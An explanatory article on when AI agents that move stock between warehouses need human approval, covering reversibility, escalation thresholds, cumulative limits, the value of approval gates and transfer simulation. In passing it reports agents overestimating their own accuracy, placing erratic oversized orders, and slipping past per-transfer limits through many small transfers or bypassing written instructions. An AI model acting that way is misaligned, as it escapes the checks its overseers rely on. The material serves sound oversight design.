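# Human approval of high-stakes, irreversible decisions by AI agents in supply chains

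## Inventory transfers, AI agents and decisions that cannot be undone

An inventory transfer moves stock from one of a company's sites to another. Companies with several warehouses do this all the time, mostly because one site has more than it will soon sell while another is about to run out. Until recently, a person entered the transfer into the company's system, even when planning software had suggested it. Some companies now leave the job to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model (the technology behind chatbots) that plan steps and act through other software, such as an ordering system. An agent can order, cancel or reroute goods in seconds, and some of these actions cannot be undone. The usual safeguard is human approval, in which the agent prepares an action and waits for an authorised person to approve, edit or reject it.

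### Why companies move stock between sites

A typical company buys or makes goods, keeps them in a few large warehouses (also called depots or distribution centres), and supplies shops, hospitals or other customers from there. It holds stock because suppliers take longer to deliver than customers will wait. The lead time is the time from ordering or dispatching goods to their arrival, and until the goods arrive a site can sell only what it already has. Each site also keeps safety stock, which is stock beyond expected demand, in case demand jumps or a truck breaks down.

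In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) built a set of agents for a large supermarket chain. The agent that writes purchase orders multiplies forecast daily demand by the sum of the lead time and a safety buffer, then subtracts current stock. With sales of 10 a day, a lead time of 6 days and a buffer of 2 days, a site holding 30 units should order 50. Ordering more would reduce the risk of running out, but extra stock ties up money and space, and food and medicine expire.

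A forecast can be right for a company as a whole but wrong for each of its sites, which leaves stock in the wrong place. *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Saravanan Venkatachalam and Arunachalam Narayanan, Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) describes a consumer goods maker with two distribution centres. Five days into a month, orders in its eastern region were more than 5% above plan, and the company's monitoring agent predicted they would be 30% above plan from day 18. In a simulation, the eastern centre ran out of stock within 14 days and its service level (roughly, the share of demand it meets on time) fell from 96% to just over 80%. The central facility had a surplus, and extra production would have been slow and expensive, so the system recommended sending 1,000 units east and left the decision to the planners.

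A transfer creates no stock, though. It protects the receiving site by leaving the sending site with less stock for its own unexpected needs. So the decision depends on knowing what the sending site will need, and that knowledge comes mostly from the company's records.

Companies keep those records in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the software they use to run sales, purchasing, inventory and accounting. *Anchor* (2026), a paper on testing agents in such software, describes the ERP as the system of record, meaning the authoritative database for an operational process. Its records can still be wrong. Bandara and colleagues list shrinkage (theft and loss), misallocated goods and typing errors among the reasons recorded stock differs from what is on the shelf. Much business is also still done by email and phone. If a customer has placed an order by phone and nobody has entered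 it, an agent that reads only the database will plan as if the order did not exist.

### From recommendations to orders

Planning software has long calculated reorder quantities and transfers. Planners run it weekly, monthly or quarterly, read the output, talk to other departments and decide what to do. In the supermarkets that Bandara and colleagues studied, coordinators typically built the daily dispatch plans in spreadsheets. These methods are slow, but a bad recommendation does little harm as long as somebody notices it before acting on it.

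An agent that can write to the ERP system removes that pause. When it places a purchase instead of suggesting one, it "converts intent into economic commitment", as Zhang (2026) writes in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*. Zhang imagines a manufacturer whose main supplier runs short. The purchasing platform, working within preset tolerances, shifts volume to a second supplier, and the parts arrive on time. But the second supplier's warranty terms are different. Weeks later defect rates rise, and the purchasing team has to work out whether anyone authorised the switch. Nothing malfunctioned, but the company had written tolerances for delivery and perhaps none for warranties.

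*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical reference, describes how such an agent works. When stock of an item falls below its reorder point, the inventory system sends a signal that automatically starts the agent. The agent compares suppliers on lead time, price and quality, then writes a purchase order into the ERP system. Orders above a threshold pause, and a procurement manager receives a request for approval. Orders below the threshold can go out without anyone seeing them first.

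Lemvigh-Müller, Denmark's largest wholesaler of steel and technical equipment, receives thousands of supplier confirmations every month as emails and PDFs, some of them ten pages or longer. Buyers used to check each one against the original purchase order. Three AI agents now do this, according to SAP's *Lemvigh-Müller* (2026), a case study by the company that makes the wholesaler's ERP software. If a confirmation matches the order, the process continues. If the quantity, date or price differs, the agents start a follow-up or flag the case for a buyer. More than 90% of confirmations go through without human involvement, and the matching is about 98% accurate.

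These are a vendor's figures, from a rollout that began with three of the wholesaler's nine inboxes. An error rate of 2% on thousands of documents would still mean dozens of errors a month, and their effect depends on whether they occur in documents a buyer reviews or in the nine in ten that nobody opens. The agents' job is also modest, since a person or an older system had already decided what to buy.

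*Flowr* goes further, though only as a proof of concept. Its six agents forecast demand, watch stock, draft purchase orders, deal with suppliers, plan truck dispatches from the distribution centre to the shops and raise alerts. The agents do nearly all the work, but a manager must approve before a supplier order becomes firm or a truck leaves. One sample run, dated 25 March 2026, produced orders worth $30,203 and marked two items for a person to check: avocados, because demand had jumped to 52% above its four-week average, and rice, because the usual supplier had become unreliable and the alternative charged 10.9% more. Supply-chain managers who knew the manual process rated the purchase orders 4.7 out of 5. In a sample dispatch plan the trucks covered 185 km, against 221 km for the manual one. Bandara and colleagues evaluated their own system, so the ratings deserve somewhat less weight.

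Other systems move goods without human approval. Walmart (2025) describes its "Self-Healing Inventory" as software that detects stock imbalances and automatically redirects products before stores run short. The retailer uses it in Mexico City, among other places, and reports savings so far of more than $55 million, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Extends US Supply Chain Changes to Global Operations*. Walmart lists the system separately from its "agentic AI tools", so it may not use a language model, though *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, counts Walmart's rerouting as agentic AI. An example closer to this section's subject is an IBM agent for orders that a company cannot confirm for lack of stock. It looks for the goods in other plants and, once it has settled on a plan, can itself trigger a stock transfer order, according to SAP's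 *Accelerate order fulfillment with agentic AI*. In October 2026 SAP (2026) also presented its own assistants, which carry out work directly in company systems under existing authorisations and with as much autonomy as the customer allows.

Despite announcements like these, most warehouses do not run themselves. *AI's new mandate in supply chains*, by the consultancy BCG, finds that most deployments are still copilots (assistants that answer and suggest) or narrow automation, and that only 30% of companies report measurable value from AI. Gieger and Metzger (2026) are enthusiasts, and Metzger heads industry AI at SAP, but they too wrote in September 2026, in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, that most supply chains still need people to interpret the software's output and act on it across disconnected systems. Microsoft has deployed more than 25 agents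 and applications in its own supply chains, yet one of the three examples it showcases in *Supply Chain 2.0* is an agent that only recommends how to ship.

### In the loop and on the loop

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person to decide before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. If that person is asleep, busy or wrong about how urgent the matter is, the goods stay where they are in the first case and move in the second.

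An approval gate is a point where the agent must stop until an authorised person approves, edits or rejects a proposed action. It is one way to keep a human in the loop. A planner who reads a forecast and types in the order herself is also in the loop, but she has to work out the order. A manager at an approval gate receives a finished proposal and can approve it with a click, which is far quicker but makes it easier to do so without paying attention.

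Usage of these terms varies, so a product's label is a poor guide to how it works. Supply Chain Management Review describes its two-warehouse case as human *on* the loop because the agents monitor the network without anyone having to start them. But the planners approve the transfer before it happens, which puts them *in* the loop by the definitions above. Many companies will want both arrangements at once. At Lemvigh-Müller, confirmations that match are processed automatically, and those that deviate can wait for a buyer.

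*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined tool calls, the single actions that an agent takes through other software, by customers' agents built on its models. About 73% of the calls had a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. Roughly half of the activity was software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy, so the irreversible share is probably higher for an agent that dispatches trucks. If that share is still close to 0.8%, a company could require human approval for every irreversible action and let the agent do most of its work without it.

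Governments have started to recommend human approval of high-stakes decisions by AI agents. In January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for AI agents that its digital ministry calls the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework asks companies to define checkpoints that require human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, according to *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

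### What "irreversible" means

Almost everything an agent does in an ERP system creates a record that someone can cancel, but cancelling the record doesn't always undo its physical effects. *Anchor* describes ERP-Bench, a test that grades agents only on the final state of the database. That is a sensible way to score a test, but in a real company a transfer order makes people pick goods and load a truck. If someone cancels the order an hour later, the database is corrected but the truck is still on its way.

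An irreversible action is one that a company cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost or delay comparable to the harm the action does. The definition includes the second case because actions that are strictly impossible to undo are fairly rare. Missing a delivery deadline is one of them, since delivering the next day does not make the delivery on time. Similarly, the rules for medicines often prevent a chilled medicine that has left controlled storage from going back on sale, even if the truck turns round within the hour.

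Reversal can also be possible but expensive. A company can recall an ordinary truck, but it pays for the return trip and unloading. If that costs as much as the mistake would have, the company gains nothing by correcting it. Reversal can also be slow. If an agent cancels a production slot at a factory and the factory gives it to another product, the company may get a new slot at no extra charge, but only weeks later, after its shelves have emptied and it has lost sales it can't recover.

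An action can become harder to undo within a day. Cancelling a transfer is free before anyone has picked the goods, takes some labour once they are on the truck, and may be pointless after the truck has left. In *Commit distance*, the software company TinyFish uses the title phrase to mean how far a consequence travels before somebody can interrupt it, and distinguishes this from how much autonomy the agent has. For example, a tightly limited agent can still send a payment that no bank will return.

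A mistaken order is also harder to undo once others have reacted to it. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) warns that a local error spreads fast in networks with several levels of warehouses and suppliers, because each level treats the orders it receives as a sign of demand. One mistaken order from a depot can lead the central warehouse to order more from the factory and the factory to buy more material, and cancelling the depot's order does not cancel those later orders.

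An action deserves a manager's time when it is hard to undo and a mistake would be expensive. Irreversibility alone is not enough. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which cannot be unsent but usually does no harm. Putting a box of gloves on the wrong truck is similar.

### The running example

The following case is invented, and its numbers stay fixed throughout. A company stores a chilled medicine in two depots, North and South.

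| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Units in stock | 900 | 200 |
| Units sold per day | 60 | 50 |
| Days until the next supply arrives | 10 | 10 |

The company's AI agent proposes sending 300 units from North to South. The transfer takes 2 days and costs $1,500. Each sale a depot loses for lack of stock costs the company $40.

The manager who has to approve the transfer knows that a hospital has ordered 250 units from North and that the company will owe a $50,000 penalty if it fails to deliver them. Nobody has entered that order in the system, so the agent did not account for it in its proposal.

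## Deciding which transfers need a manager's approval

The example company has to decide in advance which actions the agent can take alone. That depends on how much a mistake would cost, whether anyone could undo it and how likely the agent is to be wrong. A manager who had to approve every transfer would spend much of her day on routine ones, such as boxes of gloves, and would probably stop reading the proposals closely. If no transfers needed approval, the agent would ship the 300 units and the company would owe the hospital the $50,000 penalty.

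### Sorting actions by risk

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats risk as a combination of how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. A failure is worse if the agent can change data instead of only reading it, and worse still if the change is hard to reverse, for example because it commits the company to a contract or a sale. Failures become more likely as the task gets more complex and the agent gets more freedom to choose its own steps.

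One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn this into a policy. Dayos, which sells automation software for business systems, scored every type of request to its own IT help desk on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of the requests, such as password resets, were minor and fully reversible. The agent handles those without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not work on the last 10%, which includes security changes.

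A company can let an agent act alone, require approval, or forbid an action entirely. In a warehouse, the agent might move gloves by itself, ask before moving the chilled medicine, and have no power to order the destruction of stock. The audits at Dayos are harder to copy, because they work only if someone can still correct the mistake later. An engineer there can fix a bad password reset after two weeks. Two weeks after a bad transfer, both depots would already have received their next supply, and the company couldn't recover the lost sales.

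Sorting by type also works less well for transfers than for password resets, because transfers vary more. Sending 300 units south is usually a good idea, but it would be a terrible one in the week of the hospital's order. Companies therefore usually add a rule that checks each action as it comes up.

### The usual rule and its gaps

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a common version of this rule. The agent escalates, meaning that it hands the decision to a person, if any one of these conditions holds:

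- its estimated chance of success is below a threshold;
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions;
- the cost is above the amount the agent may spend alone.

The rule would stop the 300-unit transfer, but only because of the second condition. The agent has no reason to doubt its plan, and $1,500 for transport is unlikely to exceed anyone's spending limit.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows how to calculate the confidence threshold from the cost of a review, c, and the cost of a mistake, L. If the agent is right with probability x, acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − x)·L. The agent should act alone only if that loss is less than c, which means x must be above 1 − c/L. If a review costs $25 and a mistake costs $50,000, the threshold is 99.95%, so the agent could skip the manager only if it were wrong less than once in 2,000 proposals.

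That calculation assumes the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a reviewer who is right with probability q. Its reviewer is a more senior AI agent, but the algebra also applies to a manager. Once the agent has finished its own work, the threshold becomes q − c/L. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time therefore lowers it from 99.95% to 89.95%, which gives the agent less reason to ask for help.

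A threshold is useful only if the agent's confidence is reliable, and often it isn't. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions with known outcomes, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose to act on it or escalate. To find a model's own threshold, they told it how accurate such predictions usually are and looked for the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. For GPT-5-mini this was 53%, so it often acted on predictions that were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. For GPT-5-nano, from the same family, it was 91%. Two other models escalated so often that their estimated thresholds were above 100%.

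Without that hint about accuracy, the models overestimated themselves in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but the average hid underestimates of as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimates of as much as 27 on toxic comments. When the experimenters told the same model that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, and gave it more room to reason, its share of correct choices between acting and escalating rose from 65% to 87%. These are small models by current standards, and newer ones may estimate their accuracy better. But two models from one family differed so much that a company should measure how well the agent it uses estimates its own accuracy.

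It can do that with past cases. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that helps prepare quotes for business customers. The assistant calculates its confidence from the probabilities that the underlying model assigns to the possible answers. The designers then use test cases to find the lowest threshold at which at most 10% of the accepted decisions are wrong. A 10% error rate may be acceptable for quotes, but if each mistake cost $50,000, the average loss would be $5,000 per accepted decision. The target error rate therefore has to depend on the size of the loss.

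Even a well-measured threshold wouldn't have caught the hospital's order, because the transfer looks sound in the records the agent can read. The agent could learn from past cases that a few transfers in every hundred go wrong for reasons outside the database, but it couldn't use those cases to predict which ones.

The irreversibility test works better here, provided that the list of actions needing approval includes the right ones. In the software, a transfer of gloves and a transfer of chilled medicine may be the same command with a different product number, so the list has to specify goods as well as commands. Lists also have gaps, and IMDA recommends that the system refuse by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

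The best available guide to how many actions such a list would stop is a February 2026 study by Anthropic, in which 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public interface and had its own model, Claude, classify each one. For privacy reasons, nobody could check the classifications against the underlying data, although the company validated the method on internal data where it could. Claude also classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It tended to label calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the share overseen by a person is probably lower than its classifications indicate.

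The sample leans towards software work partly because it counts calls instead of tasks, so a job with hundreds of small file edits counts hundreds of times. Some calls were probably tests or simulations with no real effect. For supply chains, the biggest weakness may be that Claude judged each call in isolation. A call that creates a transfer order looks like an ordinary database change, and nothing in it shows that a truck will leave an hour later.

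The cost test is the easiest to write and probably the most misleading for transfers. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files expense claims and flags anything over $100. That limit is reasonable for expenses, because the company can lose only about $80 on a wrong $80 claim. But the medicine transfer costs $1,500 and can cause a loss of $50,000. A useful limit would apply to the largest plausible loss, which a company can work out only if it knows who depends on the stock.

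Another gap in all three conditions is that they apply only to actions. If the agent sees South's stock falling and proposes nothing, no rule sends that decision to anyone. South would run out after four days, six days before its next supply, and lose 300 sales at $40 each. So it makes sense to alert a manager to a predicted shortage even when the agent proposes no transfer.

### Small transfers that add up

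Suppose the company lets the agent send up to 50 units of the medicine without approval. North has 900 units, expects to sell 600 before its next supply and owes the hospital 250, so it can spare 50. The first transfer of 50 is harmless, but a second leaves the hospital short and costs the company $50,000. With six such transfers, the agent could move 300 units without approval, even though a single transfer of 300 would need it.

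The agent may get around the limit without intending to, for example by topping up South every morning. It may also act repeatedly on one wrong number. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads to a series of bad reorders. A check on each order separately would pass all of them, because each is small and consistent with the false figure.

So limits have to apply to running totals as well as to single transfers. A limit of 50 units a day would still let 300 units leave within six days. The natural period for the total is the ten days until North's next supply, since North cannot replace what it sends before then. The total should include transfers by every agent and every person, because otherwise two agents with separate limits could empty the depot between them. The company should enforce this limit in the software that carries out transfers. For higher-risk actions,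 IMDA prefers such system-level rules to written instructions, which it warns an agent may bypass or "forget".

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, does something similar with its payroll agent, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets rules for individual expense claims and a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. The hardware blocks anything outside those limits, so the agent cannot pay out more than the ceiling even if every individual payment looks acceptable.

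A manager can also approve the total directly by approving a plan. Anthropic found that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests, so its coding product can show the whole plan first and let the user edit and approve it once. Anthropic's usage data showed some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, partly because step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. For the medicine, a manager could approve a week's transfers between North and South together. She would then see that they add up to 300 units, which is hard to notice in six separate requests.

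### What a gate is worth

These rules identify the actions that might deserve a manager's time. A short calculation shows how much the benefit of an approval gate depends on what she does with the proposals.

Let p be the chance that a proposal is bad. A bad proposal loses L if it goes ahead, and a good one gains B. With no gate, everything goes ahead, and the average proposal is worth

(1 − p)·B − p·L.

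With a gate, the manager catches a share r of the bad proposals and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones. Each review costs c, and waiting for it costs D on average. If a rejected proposal gains and loses nothing, the average proposal is now worth

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − r)·L − c − D.

The value of the gate, V, is the difference between the two:

**V = p·r·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c − D**

The first term is the loss the manager prevents, the second is the gain lost when she rejects good proposals, and the rest is the cost of asking her.

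For the medicine, suppose that 5% of proposals are bad and that a bad one costs the $50,000 penalty. The manager wrongly rejects 3% of the good ones, each of which would have gained $9,000 (a company would estimate this gain by simulating the transfer). A review costs $25 of her time, and for now the wait costs nothing. If she catches half of the bad proposals, the gate prevents an average of $1,250 of losses per proposal but loses about $257 of gains. After subtracting the $25 review cost, the net benefit is about $970 per proposal.

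| Share of bad proposals she catches (r) | Value of the gate per proposal (V) |
|---|---|
| 100% | about $2,220 |
| 50% | about $970 |
| 13.6% | about $60 |
| 0% | about −$280 |

The 13.6% comes from research on how well people catch AI errors. At that rate the gate barely pays for itself, and below about 11% the company would do better without it. The stakes and the manager's salary are the same in every row. A gate is worth little if the reviewer rarely catches errors, even when the potential loss is large.

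With these numbers, each extra percentage point of detection is worth $25 per proposal, which is the full cost of a review. A manager who doubled her reading time would need to catch only one more of every hundred bad proposals to justify it. Wrongly rejected transfers cost about ten times as much as her time. An overcautious manager who rejected 15% of the good proposals would eliminate the gate's value even if she caught half of the bad ones.

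As the agent makes fewer errors, requiring a manager's approval stops being worthwhile sooner if she catches fewer of the bad proposals. If she catches half of them, approval is worthwhile until the agent's error rate falls to about 1.2%. That threshold rises to about 4.2% if she catches only 13.6%, which is just below the 5% error rate assumed here.

Requiring approval for cheap goods almost always loses money. If a mistaken shipment of gloves loses $200 and a good one gains $40, a manager who catches half of the mistakes saves $5 per proposal and costs $25. The real cost is probably higher, because r is unlikely to stay fixed as the queue grows and each glove shipment she reviews leaves her less attention for the medicine.

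The formula is rough, partly because it ignores the manager's power to edit. Changing 300 units to 50, for example, would avoid the penalty and still help South a little. The formula also uses averages, so a small company that couldn't survive a single $50,000 loss might sensibly keep a gate with a slightly negative V. Most importantly, r depends on the kind of error. This manager will almost certainly catch this one because she knows about the hospital's order, but she may be much worse at noticing that an order is twice as large as it should be.

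### Unusual orders and hard limits

Oversized orders are a known weakness of AI agents. Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues studied them in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, using a classroom simulation called the Beer Game. The four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain. An order takes a week to arrive, and the shipment takes two more. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs 1.00. The players can't talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

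In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. Human players often turn this small increase into large swings in orders at the factory, partly because they forget about beer they have already ordered. The growth of these swings up the supply chain is called the bullwhip effect.

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents. In the best setup, total costs were 80% below the average for student teams at Georgia Tech. That average is an easy benchmark because a few teams with very high costs pull it up. The eleven teams in the 20-week comparison had costs between about 700 and 8,800, with a mean of 3,207 but a median of 1,735. The agents' best result, 652, is 62% below the median team but only 6% below the best one. GPT-5 mini without any help had costs of 2,142, which is better than the mean but worse than the median.

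The agents were also erratic. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customers and instructions every time. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run. The steadiest model, Qwen-3 4B, averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847.

They call the pattern behind this "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares orders over time within one game. Agent bullwhip compares the same week's order across repeated games, where any difference must come from the agents. It occurs when the variance of that order grows from one level of the chain to the next, or from one week to the next at the same level. The variance grew in both ways. The retailer's orders barely differed between games, while the distributor's and the factory's differed a lot, and more so in later weeks. This variation remained even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every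 week.

A simplified mathematical model in the paper shows why small inconsistencies matter. Each level forecasts demand from the orders it receives, giving a weight λ to the latest one, and aims to hold enough stock for θ weeks of that forecast. Random variation in one level's orders then grows, at each level above it, by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

For example, if θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, then Γ = 2.6. Three levels up, the variance is at least 2.6³ (about 18) times as large.

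Long and colleagues found that orders remained about as erratic when they asked the agents for 10 or 100 answers per decision and used the most common one. They argue that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy to begin with. An agent that overreacts to unfilled orders will do so in most of its answers, so taking the most common one doesn't correct the error.

Two other measures worked. One was a hard limit on each agent's total spending, set at twice total customer demand. The other was further training on many simulated games with random demand, in which the model learned to favour decisions that led to lower costs.

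| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Mean cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

After training, no order at any level exceeded 100 cases, even without a spending limit. This training used costs from the whole chain. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each level on that level's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. A company might have the same problem if it judged North's agent only by North's results and South's only by South's.

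The results support IMDA's advice that unusual actions should need a person's approval; its example is a delivery route twice as long as the median. Customer demand, which Long and colleagues used for their limit, is a better reference for identifying unusual orders than the agent's own recent orders. The agent doesn't control demand, whereas a standard based on its own orders loosens as the agent becomes more erratic.

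A manager also might not stop a panic order, because agents place such orders when shelves are empty and customers are waiting, which is when a large order looks reasonable to a person. People make the same mistake in the Beer Game. One student team, which Long and colleagues excluded from the average as an anomaly, ran up costs of 208,920. A hard limit is probably a better safeguard against orders that are simply too large, because it costs almost nothing to apply to every order and is unaffected by fatigue or alarm.

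Limits are hard to set, though. A loose limit offers little protection, and a tight one stops the agent from responding to a real surge in demand. A company can reduce this problem by letting the agent act freely below the limit and letting a manager authorise exceptions above it. The manager would then see few requests, each with an obvious reason to look closely.

The medicine transfer shows that a sensible limit can still allow a shortage. Suppose the company required North to keep three days' sales, 180 units, in reserve until its next supply. The agent could then send 120 units instead of 300, but North would still be 70 units short of the hospital's 250. Someone would have had to know about the order to set the limit correctly.

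## Simulating a transfer and presenting it to the manager

The $9,000 gain assumed for a good transfer comes from a simulation, a program that estimates what would happen at each depot with and without the transfer. The manager who approves the transfer relies heavily on that estimate, so she needs to know how the program reached it and what it left out.

### Simulating the transfer step by step

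The program first copies the current stock, open orders and lead times so it can simulate a transfer without changing the real records. In *SPORD* (2026), a simulation proposes plans and an optimisation program chooses among them. This planning method tracks the stock on hand, the inventory position (which also counts stock on its way) and the backlog of unfilled customer orders. For a medicine, the copy also needs each batch's expiry date.

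The agent's proposal then has to become exact inputs, such as the product, the quantity, the two depots and the date. *SupplyNet* (2026), a simulator for learning about supply chains, requires its language model to give order quantities as whole numbers and suppliers as codes, in a fixed format that the simulation reads directly. The simulator could not calculate a result from a vaguer answer, such as "a pallet or two".

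Next, the program draws random demand for each depot on each of the ten days until the next supply. In the running example, daily demand at each depot has a standard deviation of 15 units, so it falls within 15 units of the average on about two days in three. Ten days of demand at both depots make one demand path, and the program might draw 1,000 paths.

It runs each path twice, once with the transfer and once without. Because both runs use the same path, any difference in their results comes from the transfer and not from chance differences in customer demand. In this example, reusing the paths also cuts the number of runs needed by more than half.

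The simulator has to process each day's events in a fixed order. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), an open simulator for comparing inventory methods, first works out how much of each order the supplying site can fill, then updates deliveries, and then draws customer demand. A request for 300 units from a depot holding 200 therefore moves only 200. The user also chooses whether unmet demand is backlogged or counted as lost sales. The medicine's customers buy elsewhere, so each unit the depot can't supply is a lost sale that costs the company $40.

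Finally, the program compares shortages, costs and expired stock at every affected site. Expiry can change the result. For example, without the transfer, North would have about 300 units left when its next supply arrives, enough for five more days of sales. If those units expired two days later, about 180 would go to waste, which would strengthen the case for sending them south.

For two depots, all this takes a computer well under a second. A digital twin, a detailed model of a particular real system, can take much longer. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) connected a language model to one. In a timed test, the simulation took 131 seconds, excluding startup, and the whole cycle took almost ten minutes. Only three of the eight cases that began with a person's request met all expectations. In two of those three, the system interpreted the request correctly, but its strategy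 failed a throughput requirement in simulation and was correctly blocked. The other five cases stopped early or lacked complete evidence, so a company can't assume that every proposal will come with a usable simulation.

### What the transfer gains

Without the transfer, South loses about 300 sales and North loses almost none. With the transfer, stock equals expected sales in both places, at 600 units in North and 500 in South. The goods arrive about two days before South would run out.

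Each depot then has exactly enough for average demand, which means that it runs short about half the time. A standard formula gives the average shortage without any simulation, provided that demand follows a normal distribution (the bell curve):

expected lost sales = s · [φ(z) − z · (1 − Φ(z))], where z = (stock − expected demand) / s.

Here s is the standard deviation of demand over the whole period, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of the area under it below z. Over ten days of independent demand, s is 15 × √10, or about 47.4 units. Stock equals expected demand at both depots, so z is 0 and the formula gives 0.399 × 47.4, or about 19 lost sales at each depot.

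The transfer therefore reduces total lost sales from about 300 to about 38. The 262 sales it saves are worth about $10,500, or roughly $9,000 after subtracting $1,500 in transport costs. A simulation is needed when the formula's assumptions fail, for example because batches expire or several trucks arrive on different days.

Results vary a good deal around the average. Neither depot runs short in a quarter of the runs, but for each depot, lost sales exceed 78 in 5% of the runs. After transport costs, the transfer gains more than about $5,900 in 95% of the runs. It can't gain more than $10,500, because 300 extra units can't save more than 300 sales. A thousand runs are enough to estimate the average gain to within about $100. More runs would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow the range of outcomes, which comes from variation in customer demand.

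That range also depends on each day's demand being independent. If the forecast is instead wrong by the same amount every day, perhaps because flu season came early, the standard deviation over ten days is 150 units instead of 47.4. Each depot then loses about 60 sales on average, and the average gain falls to about $5,800. The transfer is still a good one, but a manager who saw only the first set of results would be too confident in it.

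### Adding the hospital's order

None of these runs includes the 250 units the hospital ordered from North. If someone enters the order and North sets those units aside, the results change as follows.

| | Lost sales without the transfer | Lost sales with the transfer | Sales saved | Gain after transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded orders only | 300 | 38 | 262 | about $9,000 |
| Hospital order included | 304 | 269 | 35 | about −$110 |

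After the transfer, with the hospital's units set aside, North has only 350 units for ordinary customers, who want about 600. The 250 sales it loses almost cancel out the sales saved at South, and transport costs more than the difference. If nobody sets the hospital's units aside, North sells them to ordinary customers and the company also owes the $50,000 penalty.

The simulation's result followed correctly from its data, but the data didn't match actual conditions. More runs or a better demand model would have produced the same recommendation with greater apparent precision.

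Rejecting the transfer isn't quite enough to protect the hospital either. On average, North would have 300 units left after ten days, but ordinary demand varies, so there is about a 15% chance of having fewer than 250. The manager should also get the order into the system, so that North reserves the stock.

She could reduce the transfer to 50 units instead of rejecting it. That protects the hospital's order if North reserves the units, but saves only about 35 sales, worth about $1,390, so it makes sense only if shipping costs less than that. Even the best quantity, about 175 units, would gain only about $640 if transport still cost $1,500, because the company is short of the medicine and transfers can't do much about that.

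### Why an edited transfer needs a new simulation

An edit to one shipment can change what other sites need. Oracle's *Example of Simulation of Changes to Inventory Rebalancing Recommendations*, from the business-software company's documentation, shows this with five sites. Two have spare units and three are short:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare units | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
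| Units short | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 7 |

The software starts with M3, the site with the largest shortage. It sends M3 6 units from M2, because goods from there arrive soonest, and the other 3 from M1. M5 has the next largest shortage and gets 7 units from M1. M4 then gets 1 unit from M1, leaving M1 with 1 spare unit.

A planner notices that M3 will receive two partial shipments, although M1 has enough to send all 9 units. She changes M1's shipment to 9, locks it in the plan and runs the simulation again. M1 now has only 3 units left, and M2 still has its 6. M5 has the largest remaining shortage, so the software sends it 6 units from M2 and 1 from M1. M4 again gets 1 unit from M1.

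| | Original plan | After the planner's change |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments to M3 | 6 from M2 and 3 from M1 | 9 from M1 |
| Shipments to M5 | 7 from M1 | 6 from M2 and 1 from M1 |
| Shipments to M4 | 1 from M1 | 1 from M1 |
| Total shipments | 4 | 4 |

The planner has merged the shipments to M3 but split the one to M5, so the total stays at four, which nobody would notice from the edited row alone. No plan could cover all the shortages with three shipments, because M2 has too little for either M3 or M5, and M1 has only 12 of the 16 units needed to supply both. The change may still be worthwhile if M3 has less room to unload trucks than M5.

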